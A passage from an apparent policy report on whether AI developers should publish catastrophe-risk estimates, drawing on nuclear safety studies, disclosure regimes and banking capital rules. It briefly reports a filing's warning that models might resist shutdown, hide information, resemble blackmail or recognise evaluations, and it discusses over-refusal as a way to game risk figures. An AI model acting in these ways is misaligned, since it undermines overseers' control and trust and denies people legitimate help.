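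Owners also used PSA to get safety requirements relaxed. For example, the Commission let the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa test certain valves every ten years instead of every two. Lochbaum regards such changes as cutting safety to save money. The committee replies that removing requirements that do little for safety is reasonable, and that the Commission also considers safety margins and monitors the plant afterwards. Both agree that PSA affected what the plants did, but the public couldn't see the updated studies that would have helped it judge who was right.

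It is harder to show that PSA made the industry safer overall. According to the Electric Power Research Institute, the average core damage frequency fell nearly threefold between 1992 and 2000. But this figure is calculated, and the institute attributes the fall partly to a better understanding of the risks. Recalculations like the one at Watts Bar would lower the average without any change to the reactors. The institute also reports that emergency shutdowns fell more than fourfold and significant safety events about tenfold. These are counts of real events, so they are better evidence that plants improved, but they don't show that PSA caused the improvement.

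Most of these benefits came from doing the analysis. Owners would have learned that their pump seals were weak even if the results had never been published. Publication had a smaller and different effect. It exposed the false confidence of 1975, let Lochbaum compare plants and test a component, and prompted the regulator's advisers to admit that the public needed better access.

### What AI developers don't have

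Reactors were easier to assess than AI models. Rasmussen's team had only about 200 reactor-years of commercial experience, with no core melts, but it had data on pumps, pipes and valves. AI developers have no comparable record of how often their safeguards fail. Last year's failure rate also may not reliably predict this year's, because attackers keep looking for new ways past the filters.

Nuclear engineers could also concentrate on one event. A large release of radioactivity from a reactor almost always requires the fuel to melt, so every plant can report a core damage frequency even if its owner can't predict how many people would die. The AI risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control do not all depend on a single event. A count of filter failures, for example, would not cover a model that evades its developer's oversight.

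Reactors stay in service for decades, which gives analysts time to correct a risk study, but Lochbaum found that the public versions of these studies were out of date within ten years. An AI developer may replace its model before outside reviewers finish assessing it.

The nuclear regulator could demand a study from every plant owner, question its assumptions and order more inspections. No AI regulator yet does this with a developer's risk estimate. Without such a regulator, the public could quote a published total for AI risk but not check it, as with the total in the 1975 summary.

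## Does publishing risk information change what firms do?

Without a regulator to act on it, a published AI risk estimate would have to influence developers mostly through its readers, such as customers who leave or investors who sell. For decades, governments have made firms in other industries publish facts about their products, hoping that public pressure would lead to better conduct. Sometimes it does, but some firms have improved the published figure without reducing the harm, and in one case patients ended up worse off.

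### How disclosure is supposed to work

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes an "action cycle" in which users must notice the information, understand it and act on it. The firm must then notice what users are doing and respond as policymakers wanted. The effect can shrink at every step. If a quarter of Northfield's customers noticed its risk estimate, half of those understood it, and a tenth of those switched to a rival, Northfield would lose only 1.25% of its customers.

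Fung and colleagues think that people use information when it reaches them at the time and place of a decision, in a form that fits their habits, as a hygiene grade in a restaurant window does. Reports of medical errors in American hospitals don't reach patients this way. A 1999 study found that these errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year and that some hospitals were ten times safer than others, but patients often can't choose their hospital, and those who can tend to ask their doctor or family. Errors are also hard to tell from bad luck, and often only a few people are present when one happens.

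Disclosure can change behaviour without achieving its purpose. Nutrition labels encouraged companies to sell healthier foods, but they also led some dieters to buy low-fat products that were high in calories. Unlike a legal standard, disclosure lets a firm decide whether and how to respond. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, examined eighteen disclosure policies and concluded that such policies are often ineffective or even counterproductive.

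### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades in January 1998, two months after a hidden-camera television report on filthy restaurant kitchens. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but now they also issued a card with an A, B or C for the window. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), compared inspection scores, restaurant revenue and hospital admissions before and after the change. The cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Revenue hadn't depended on hygiene before, but restaurants with an A now earned about 5% more than they would have with a B. Admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California.

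Scores could have risen because inspectors became more generous, so Jin and Leslie needed the fall in hospital admissions to show that kitchens really were cleaner.

In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found a different explanation for the fall. Before grading began, Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently caused mainly by contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Cases then fell across the region, and they fell at least as much in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants.

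| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces grades) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues also ran the original statistical model on the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, and found nearly the same "effect" there. The model compared food-related illness with other digestive disorders, on the assumption that both followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues removed this assumption and compared Los Angeles with its neighbours, the effect disappeared.

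In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) still found a clear fall compared with central and northern California, but not compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. This is possible, but it would be odd for the grades to help Orange County more than Los Angeles in their first year, and Ho and colleagues found no significant sign of such spillovers.

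The grades may still have prevented some illness. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues acknowledged that their improved methods couldn't reliably detect even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions. They also didn't re-examine the findings on revenue and scores. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a later experiment in San Francisco, supports the view that customers react to scores. When the review site Yelp displayed hygiene scores, intended purchases at low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others.

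Without the evidence on illness, however, scores could have risen partly or entirely because inspectors became more generous. The Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil direct, reports that Ho found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. Their claim that simple grades improve public health had rested mainly on the Los Angeles study, and nearly 30 places have adopted restaurant grading since that study came out.

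### Reports from water suppliers

The evidence that disclosure changes conduct is stronger for drinking water. In 1996 Congress required community water suppliers to give their customers a yearly report on contaminants and any breaches of legal standards. Suppliers serving 10,000 people or more had to mail the report. Smaller suppliers could publish it instead, and very small ones could provide it on request.

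*The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) covers 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Bennear and Olmstead compared the change in violations at suppliers that had to mail reports with the change at smaller ones that didn't. Mailing reduced total violations by 30% to 44%. According to their summary of the study, the large suppliers had averaged about one violation every two years, so this would mean roughly one every three to three and a half years. The more serious health violations fell by 40% to 57%.

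Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, repeated the work with more than 46,000 water suppliers. They matched suppliers that faced each requirement with similar ones that didn't, and found that disclosure cut health violations by about a third, a reduction that lasted at least four years. Mailing the reports or posting them online had little clear effect beyond that of the basic duty to disclose.

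This result doesn't fit the action cycle well. Customers can't switch water companies, and the drinking water they could replace with bottled water is a tiny part of what they buy. In the Massachusetts study, Bennear and Olmstead thought suppliers feared a political reaction. They doubted the reports had taught suppliers anything, since suppliers already had to report violations to the state. But in the national study, the effect didn't vary with customers' income, race or politics, so Baker and colleagues now think it more likely that suppliers learned from compiling the reports and improved their processes. They couldn't test this because they had no data on those processes. Managers may also have disliked sending their neighbours a list of failures.

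Reported violations are an imperfect measure. An audit estimated that states correctly reported only 76% of health violations to the federal government. Earlier research also found suppliers timing or choosing their samples to avoid finding violations, which Baker and colleagues couldn't check for nationally. They found no sign that suppliers fought bacteria by adding more disinfectant, which creates chemicals that may cause cancer.

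The closest AI equivalent to a water violation is a confirmed safeguard failure, since both can be counted and compared with a rule. The water studies are therefore better evidence for publishing safeguard failures than for publishing the probability of a catastrophe. They also suggest that publication can have an effect even when the government already has the information.

### Report cards for heart surgeons

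In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for bypass surgery. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, when Pennsylvania began publishing both. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can see signs of danger that aren't in the states' data. They can therefore lower their published death rates by operating on healthier patients.

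A published death rate can fall while more people die. Suppose a hospital operates on 100 healthier patients, of whom 2 die, and 50 sicker ones, of whom 5 die. Its death rate is 7 in 150, or 4.7%. It then turns away 40 of the sicker patients, and 8 of them die without surgery, whereas 4 would have died with it. Of the 110 patients it still treats, 3 die, so its published rate falls to 2.7%. But deaths among the original 150 people have risen from 7 to 11.

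Earlier studies of New York had found large improvements, but they looked only at patients who had surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) instead covers elderly Americans who went to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. Hospitals can't easily choose these patients, because a heart attack is an emergency. The paper compares trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states.

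Because of the report cards, the patients who received bypasses were about 4% to 5% healthier, as measured by their hospital care in the previous year. Heart attack patients as a whole didn't become healthier. Surgeons performed more bypasses, but the entire increase was among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients became about 2.3 percentage points more likely to return to hospital with heart failure, on a base of 9.4%. Their death rate rose significantly in one version of the analysis but not in the other. In an earlier survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons admitted that the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

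The one benefit of the report cards was that more of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better at treating them. Dranove and colleagues still conclude that the cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. The study covers only two states and the first few years, and the researchers assume nothing else changed there at the same time. The main harm to sicker patients remained when they used only nearby states for comparison.

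An AI developer could also lower its risk estimate by having its model refuse legitimate requests. Suppose Northfield stops Heron from answering any question about viruses. Northfield's estimate of the risk from biological weapons falls, but vaccine researchers lose a useful tool, and the world may be less prepared for a pandemic. The estimate wouldn't include this loss unless the company chose to count it.

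### Toxic releases that fall on paper

Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, and the public can look up the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. Fung and colleagues count this as a success because manufacturers reduced their total releases, but they also mention two ways the figures mislead. Some firms may have switched to unlisted chemicals that were perhaps more toxic. Others made only "paper" changes to their definitions or estimation methods.

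The second problem is that factories can estimate their releases instead of measuring them. A factory that uses 1,000 tonnes of a solvent and assumes that 2% escapes reports 20 tonnes. If its engineers decide that 1% is more realistic, it reports 10 tonnes the next year and appears to have halved its pollution. The new figure may well be more accurate, but the factory's actual releases haven't changed. Watts Bar's owner may have done something similar when it recalculated the plant's risk of core damage.

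It is also hard to tell how much of any real reduction came from publication. Factories began reporting when the figures began to be published, so there are no earlier figures of the same kind, and the rule took effect for factories across the country at the same time. The water studies had records of violations from before publication, and could be based on comparisons between suppliers with different duties.

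A catastrophe estimate would be even easier to change on paper, because nobody can measure a yearly risk of 1 in 30,000 the way a factory's neighbours can measure the air. Northfield could lower its estimate by changing one probability or leaving out a route to harm.

### Who would act on a catastrophe estimate?

People can protect themselves from food poisoning by avoiding a restaurant with a C hygiene grade, but cancelling a subscription to the AI model Heron gives them almost no protection, because a criminal can still use the model to attack their bank or hospital. Most potential victims of an AI catastrophe have no contract with the developer to cancel.

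Even if Heron's customers bore the whole cost of an attack, they would have little reason to leave. Heron adds 0.4 percentage points to the yearly probability of a billion-dollar cyberattack. If the damage is exactly $1 billion, the added expected loss is $4 million a year, or 40 cents for each of ten million customers. A customer who finds Heron even slightly more useful than its rivals will keep it.

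Investors read risk disclosures more carefully, but they can't lose more than they invested. Suppose Northfield is worth $100 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion and bankrupts it. The expected loss is $1 billion a year for society and $100 million for the shareholders. A safeguard that costs $200 million a year and halves the risk would save society $500 million a year but the shareholders only $50 million, so they would have a financial reason to vote against it. A pension fund that owns shares in most large companies has more reason to support the safeguard, since the disaster would damage its other investments too.

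Insurers already work with probabilities, and they can charge less or offer more cover to a developer with better safeguards. They also review their prices regularly, so a yearly estimate would suit them. But an insurer that covers the first $500 million of claims loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $1 trillion. It would press Northfield to prevent moderate disasters but have no extra reason to care about the largest. An insurer could also ask for the estimate in confidence, so this pressure doesn't depend on publication.

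Large purchasers could make a risk limit a condition of their contracts. A private company would gain little from this, for the same reason as other customers. A government has a stronger motive, because it also answers to the people a catastrophe would harm. If several government departments refused to buy models without a checked risk estimate, developers would have a commercial reason to produce one, provided the departments were willing to go without the best model.

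Employees may have the most influence of these groups in the short term. They can understand the estimate, they know which safeguards work, and a developer would struggle to replace its leading researchers. Many of them already know more than the company publishes, so an estimate may not tell them much about the danger, but it would give them a specific public claim to dispute. However, employees who own shares lose money if a release is delayed.

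Publishing risk numbers could put some pressure on developers, but the people with the most to lose have less power than anyone else to apply it. They would mostly have to act through politics, by using the numbers to argue for a law or an inspection.

### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic has already told prospective investors about catastrophic risk. The prospectus for its planned share sale devotes about 80 of its 261 main pages to risk factors and 48 to the business, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted about 38 of 277 pages to risk. Anthropic warns that its models might resist being shut down, hide information or behave in a way that resembles blackmail. It also says that models may recognise when it is evaluating them, which limits its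 ability to judge their safety.

The filing easily passes the first test in the action cycle, since its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" made international news. It does worse on the second, because the passages Reuters quotes are as vague about probability as Anthropic's risk ratings. The article's only probability of disaster comes from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%. His figure is for AI in general, so investors can't use it to compare Anthropic with OpenAI.

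The length of the warnings doesn't help with this comparison either, because companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from investors who might later claim they weren't warned. Anthropic's 80 pages could mean that its technology is more dangerous than SpaceX's, that the company is more honest, or that its lawyers are more cautious.

An investor who does understand the danger could refuse to buy the shares or offer less for them. The filing also gives that investor reasons to expect Anthropic to keep releasing models. Anthropic says that new models drive its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. It calls the returns on its safety spending unclear and doesn't disclose the amount, although it said earlier in September that safety used about 6% of its research computing power in a sample week.

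Anthropic nevertheless writes that "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI. This may be true for reliability, since customers notice when a model makes mistakes or leaks their data. It is much harder to see how the market would reward cutting the risk of a pandemic from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, especially if the company publishes neither figure. The shares weren't yet on sale when the article appeared, so no market price could show how investors had reacted. Even a low price would be hard to interpret, because the filing also warns of ordinary business risks.

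### Have scorecards changed AI developers?

Safety scorecards turn long company documents into grades, as Los Angeles did with restaurant inspection reports, so they should be easier to notice and understand than a prospectus. There is only weak evidence that they have changed what AI developers do, and on risk tolerance the evidence suggests they haven't. Stelling and colleagues gave every company a low score for risk tolerance in December 2025. Yet Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI didn't add a numeric tolerance to the frameworks they published between April and June 2026, and xAI dropped its pass marks.

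The scorecards may have had more influence on things that are easier to change, such as naming the person responsible for risk or describing how staff can raise concerns. Higher scores wouldn't prove this, because California's law and the European Code were making developers write more detailed frameworks in the same period. Scores could have risen without the scorecards, just as salmonella fell in Orange County without any grades.

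A developer can also raise its score without becoming safer. Stelling and colleagues didn't judge the quality of commitments, so a company could gain points by adding the right paragraph. To find out whether scorecards change conduct, researchers would have to track something companies can't improve by rewriting a document, such as how often outside testers get past the safeguards. They would need results from before the first scorecard and, ideally, from developers that nobody had scored. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so even a well-designed study might not detect a moderate effect.

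## Can the risk numbers of two developers be compared?

Customers, investors and insurers can use risk estimates to choose between developers only if the estimates measure the same thing. Sceptics expect that they won't, because each developer picks its own harm, period and assumptions. A ranking of the estimates may therefore mostly reflect those choices. For this reason, most comparisons of totals alone are invalid, but some narrower comparisons are still valid.

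### How identical models get different numbers

Suppose Northfield has a rival, Southmoor, whose model matches Heron in its abilities, safeguards and customers. The two companies could still define their estimates differently in at least eight ways.

| What differs | Northfield's estimate | Southmoor's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Threats covered | Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control | Cyberattacks |
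| Size of harm | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | More than 1,000 deaths |
| Period | Ten years | One year |
| Scope | All the company's models | The newest model |
| Baseline | A world without AI | A world with competitors' models |
| Safeguards | Attackers sometimes get past them | They work as designed |
| Summary figure | Mean | Median |
| Source of the judgements | Outside specialists | The company's own staff |

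Southmoor's choices in the first seven rows would normally each lower its number. If each choice only halved it, Southmoor's estimate would be 1/128 of Northfield's for an identical model. The choice in the last row could raise or lower the number.

Developers' frameworks already differ in the threats they cover. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, while a minority add dangers such as large-scale unlawful discrimination and child sexual exploitation. A developer that includes an extra threat in its total gets a higher number because its assessment is more thorough.

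The scope is hard to settle because risk depends on how people use a model. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continually updating AI risk estimates, says risk can change with the data, the computing resources and the conditions of use, even for one model. Heron would need one estimate for use by 1,000 vetted companies and another for use by the general public. Other firms also adapt models and build them into their own products, and Ziosi and colleagues find no standard way to list these dependencies. If a software firm retrains Heron and criminals misuse the result, the firm and Heron's developer might both count the risk, or neither might.

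Assumptions about safeguards matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that users can weaken these models' safeguards by retraining them. An estimate that assumes the safeguards work is therefore much less reliable for an open-weight model than for one that stays on its developer's servers.

The choice between a mean and a median can matter as much as any of these. Suppose five specialists put a risk at 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 50%. The median is 2%, but the mean is 12.5%, largely because of the 50% estimate.

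The choice of specialists can matter even more. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The concerned group, all specialists in the subject, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly "superforecasters" with strong records of prediction, put it at 0.12%, about 167 times lower. The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap is wider than it would be between two ordinary panels, but a developer that recruits its own panel can also choose who is on it.

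The problem persists when AI models make the forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four models estimated the probability that AI causes a global catastrophe by 2050. Their estimates ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

### One risk, four honest figures

Even if two developers agree on everything except the baseline and the period, their numbers can be far apart. Suppose the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people is 0.10% in a world without AI and 0.40% in the actual world, with every developer's models in use. If Northfield withdrew Heron and everyone else carried on, it would be 0.38%. Northfield could publish any of these figures:

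| Published figure | Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40% a year | None needed | The absolute risk from all sources |
| 0.30 percentage points a year | 0.40 − 0.10 | What all AI models together add |
| 0.02 percentage points a year | 0.40 − 0.38 | What Heron adds to a world with its competitors |
| 3.9% over ten years | 1 − (1 − 0.004)¹⁰ | The absolute risk over a decade, if the yearly risk stays the same |

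All four are correct, but the largest is almost 200 times the smallest.

Now suppose that Southmoor's model is more dangerous than Heron. The risk is 0.40% with Southmoor's model and would be 0.35% without it, so the model adds 0.05 percentage points. Southmoor publishes only that increase, while Northfield publishes the absolute risk of 0.40%. A newspaper that ranked the two numbers would call Southmoor eight times safer and so penalise Northfield for disclosing the absolute risk, even though Southmoor's model adds two and a half times as much risk as Heron.

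The marginal figures also leave some of the risk unassigned to any developer. Suppose there are three other developers and each adds 0.02 points, as Northfield does. The five marginal risks then total 0.13 points, less than half of the 0.30 points that AI adds. The rest is not counted because a terrorist group that lost access to one model would often use another. Withdrawing any single model would therefore reduce the risk only a little, even though withdrawing all of them would reduce it a lot.

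A LessWrong post titled *marginal risk is bs* imagines three developers that are each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The total risk is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Without one of the developers it would be 96%, so each adds only 3.2 percentage points. This example depends on the risks being very high. If each developer had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, each would add 0.98 points, and the marginal figures would add up to nearly the whole risk. At low levels of risk, a large gap like Northfield's comes mainly from attackers switching between models.

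It matters to a developer whether withholding its model would make the world safer, and marginal risk measures this. The post therefore goes too far when it dismisses marginal risk as an excuse for building dangerous systems. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that an open model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. Marginal risk is also generally easier to measure than absolute risk, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis of AI companies' policies. But the public can't use it to judge how much danger they face.

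### How the total can rise unnoticed

AI developers don't measure risk against a common baseline. Ziosi and colleagues, in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, list several baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, which reviews developers' safety policies, finds that the policies don't consistently specify whether their baseline includes existing AI models.

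Meta's framework compares its models with a world without general-purpose AI. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, as Stelling and colleagues read it, allowed the company to justify a release by its marginal risk relative to competitors. If both companies put numbers on the biological risk in the example above, Meta would probably report the 0.30 points, while Google DeepMind could report the 0.02.

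Ziosi and colleagues worry that moving baselines could produce a "boiling frog" effect, in which the total risk rises without anyone detecting it. Suppose every developer may release a model that adds no more than 0.02 percentage points to the risk from models already available. If ten developers each release three such models in a year, the total can rise by 0.6 points, from 0.40% to 1.0%, without any developer breaking the rule, and 1.0% becomes the baseline for the next year.

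A limit set relative to existing risk would be worse, because if each release could raise that risk by 5%, thirty releases would multiply it by 4.3. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to such exponential growth. It argues that developers should never justify an open-weight release by comparing it with their own previous one.

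Total risk could also rise suddenly. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes how one company might weaken its safeguards and prompt many others to do the same at once, each reasoning that the danger already exists. This reasoning fails for accidents such as harmful medical advice, because the number of people who receive it from a model grows with the model's number of users, whatever competitors do.

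Ziosi and colleagues mention European transport regulation as a similar approach. It also compares new systems with existing ones, but requires the new ones to introduce no more risk than the state of the art. Two differences help to keep total risk down in transport. The rule doesn't allow a small increase with each new system, and a new train often replaces an old one, whereas a new AI model usually adds to those that attackers can choose from.

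*Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) criticised a tentative Anthropic threshold that would allow the risk of AI misuse in a field to equal the risk of misuse without AI. It objected that the risk without AI is uncertain and may change, and that a company could choose whichever study suited it. If one study put that risk at 1 in 100 a year and another at 1 in 10,000, the company could allow itself a hundred times more risk by citing the first. The paper preferred a limit such as a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe that would have been impossible without AI.

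Measuring risk against a world without modern AI gives a fixed baseline, but that baseline is hard to estimate. As the last year without modern AI gets further away, analysts have to guess how many attacks there would have been without it. Loss of control doesn't have this problem, because the risk without AI is zero and the risk that all AI adds is therefore the absolute risk.

### What the published catastrophe probabilities measure

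Developers publish few probabilities of catastrophe, so people who want a number usually quote an executive or a survey. Four well-known sources give figures from 0.3% to 25%, but these are answers to different questions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of the future of AI going "really, really badly". According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), an interviewer had asked for his "p(doom)", a popular term for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term, and his quoted answer doesn't specify a period or how much harm he meant. Evan Hubinger's personal estimate is more definite, at more than a 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

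The other two figures come from surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly collects forecasts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave this a 0.3% chance of happening by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050.

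*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts, conducted for a project linked to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland. The survey covered 24 risks over the next five years, and each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For "dangerous capabilities", their mean estimate of the probability of a catastrophe was 21.5%, assuming that governments and companies took no further measures specific to AI. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

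| Source | Event | Period | Whose judgement | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI goes "really, really badly" | Not stated | One chief executive | 25% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | The next ten years | One researcher | More than 10% |
| LEAP | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2030 | Median expert | 0.3% |
| LEAP | The same | By 2050 | Median expert | 2% |
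| Saeri and colleagues | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | Late 2025 to late 2030 | Mean of experts | 21.5% |

The two surveys cover very different events, so the roughly 70-fold gap between their figures for the years to 2030 (21.5% and 0.3%) doesn't necessarily reflect disagreement. LEAP's event requires more than 800 million deaths, while a financial loss of just over $100 billion would be enough for Saeri and colleagues. For comparison, the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025.

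LEAP's experts also forecast a smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050, compared with 2% for the global catastrophe. The panel and the final year were the same, so the 31-fold difference comes from the size of the harm. The experts also thought that, if the smaller event happens, there is a one-in-four chance of it happening by 2031. Multiplying 62% by a quarter gives about 16%, close to the 21.5%. This check is rough, because multiplying medians is imprecise and 50 deaths is a much lower threshold than a million, but it suggests that most of the 70-fold gap comes from the definition of the event.

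Risk estimates also depend on what is assumed about the future. Saeri and colleagues found that the 21.5% estimate fell to 12% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. LEAP's median expert gave the global catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030 if AI progressed slowly and 1% if it progressed rapidly. A developer that assumes slow progress could therefore publish a much lower estimate than a rival that has identical models but assumes rapid progress.

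Other people change the meaning of these figures when they repeat them. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, citing the Axios article, describes Amodei's 25% as a chance of "human extinction" within a few decades. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives his estimate as a 10% to 25% chance of "a catastrophic outcome", and notes that "doom" means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation or loss of control to others. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) presents the survey's average probability as a share of scientists, in a headline claiming that one in five think AI could develop dangerous capabilities.

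Separate risks also can't be meaningfully added up when their categories overlap. The figures for the five most severe risks in Saeri and colleagues' survey total 90%, but this total is meaningless because an AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, could be counted under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a press release about the study, warns against combining the figures for this reason. Adding up figures could also make a developer that splits its risk into many overlapping categories look more dangerous than one that uses a few.

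### When a comparison holds

Comparing one developer's numbers over time avoids many of these problems, as long as the developer keeps the same definitions and method, because a constant error doesn't change the trend. This works for absolute risk and for marginal risk against a fixed baseline, but not when the baseline includes competitors.

Suppose last year the biological risk was 0.20% without Heron and 0.25% with it, so Heron added 0.05 points. Rivals then release similar models. The risk is now 0.38% without Heron and 0.40% with it, so Heron adds 0.02 points. Northfield's published risk has fallen by 60%, although Heron hasn't changed and the public is in more danger. Readers would see this only if Northfield also published the absolute risk.

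Comparing parts of two developers' estimates can work. In the earlier formula for biological attacks, the risk was the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that safeguards fail and the chance of success. The number of attempts is largely a fact about the world, and analysts can estimate it without looking at any company's model, as Murray and colleagues did for cyberattacks. If Northfield assumes two attempts a year and Southmoor assumes 20, the resulting tenfold difference in risk may have nothing to do with either company. Readers can put the same number of attempts into both formulas and see what difference remains.

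The chance that safeguards fail depends on the company. If the same testers spend the same time attacking both models, and get past Heron's filters in 5% of attempts and Southmoor's in 1%, the results are a useful comparison of the two companies' safeguards. They don't show which company's total risk is higher, because Southmoor's model might give attackers much better help when its filters fail. Attackers who hear that Heron's model is easier to misuse might also choose it more often. The number of attempts on Heron's model would then depend on its safeguards, and it would be wrong to use the same number in both companies' risk formulas.

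Some totals can also be compared when every known mismatch between them shifts the gap in the same direction. Hubinger and LEAP's experts estimated different events over different periods, but they do disagree. Hubinger's event, the death of all humans within ten years, would almost certainly count as LEAP's event, which also includes many lesser disasters and could happen any time until 2050. LEAP's experts should therefore give their own event a higher probability than they would give his. They gave theirs 2%, and he gave his more than 10%. Matching the definitions could only widen that fivefold gap, though the gap doesn't show who is right.

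The same reasoning applies to developers. If Southmoor made all the choices in the first table and still published a higher number than Northfield, readers could conclude that its estimate really was higher, provided the two sets of judges were similar. Correcting any of the other mismatches should raise Southmoor's number further. If Southmoor's number were lower, readers could not tell which developer's estimate was really higher.

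If the mismatches point in different directions, a gap between two developers' risk numbers indicates a real difference only if it is larger than the methods alone could produce. Lochbaum's comparison of identical reactors found that risk estimates for the same kind of accident differed by factors of ten and twenty, and analysts of banks and chemical plants have also disagreed about identical cases. A threefold gap between two AI developers is therefore weak evidence that either is safer. A thousandfold gap probably reflects a real difference, but it could be in how pessimistic the judges were, as it largely was between the concerned and sceptical forecasters. To attribute the gap to the models, the same judges would have to assess both sets of evidence.

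## What happened when other industries let firms calculate their own risk?

Authorities in banking and chemical safety have measured how much risk estimates differ when several assessors study the same loans or the same plant. The differences were large, even though both industries have much better data than AI developers. Regulators then limited which methods assessors could use, which made the results easier to compare but not necessarily more accurate.

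### How a bank's estimate sets its capital

A bank has to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators that agrees international banking rules, ties the amount of capital to risk. The bank multiplies each loan by a risk weight, adds up the results, and must hold capital worth at least 8% of the total. A €100 million loan with a risk weight of 50% needs €4 million of capital, and the same loan with a weight of 25% needs €2 million.

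Under the Committee's first rules, all banks used the same weight for each broad type of loan. The next version, Basel II, let banks calculate weights with their own models. The bank estimates the probability of default, the chance that the borrower fails to pay within a year. Under the more advanced approach, it also estimates the loss given default, the share of the loan it would then lose. The Committee's formula turns these figures into a risk weight. The weight is proportional to the loss given default, so a bank that estimates this loss at 20% needs half as much capital as one that estimates it at 40%.

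The Committee wanted capital requirements to reflect risk more closely. But capital costs a bank more than borrowed money, so the reform also gave banks a reason to prefer low risk estimates.

### Thirty-two banks, the same borrowers

Critics soon noticed that banks' average risk weights differed widely. In the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), they ranged from 11% to 62% across 67 banks. Some of this variation is justified, since a bank that lends mainly to governments takes less risk than one that lends mainly to companies. The Committee attributed up to three-quarters of the variation to real differences in risk, and the rest to the practices of banks and their regulators.

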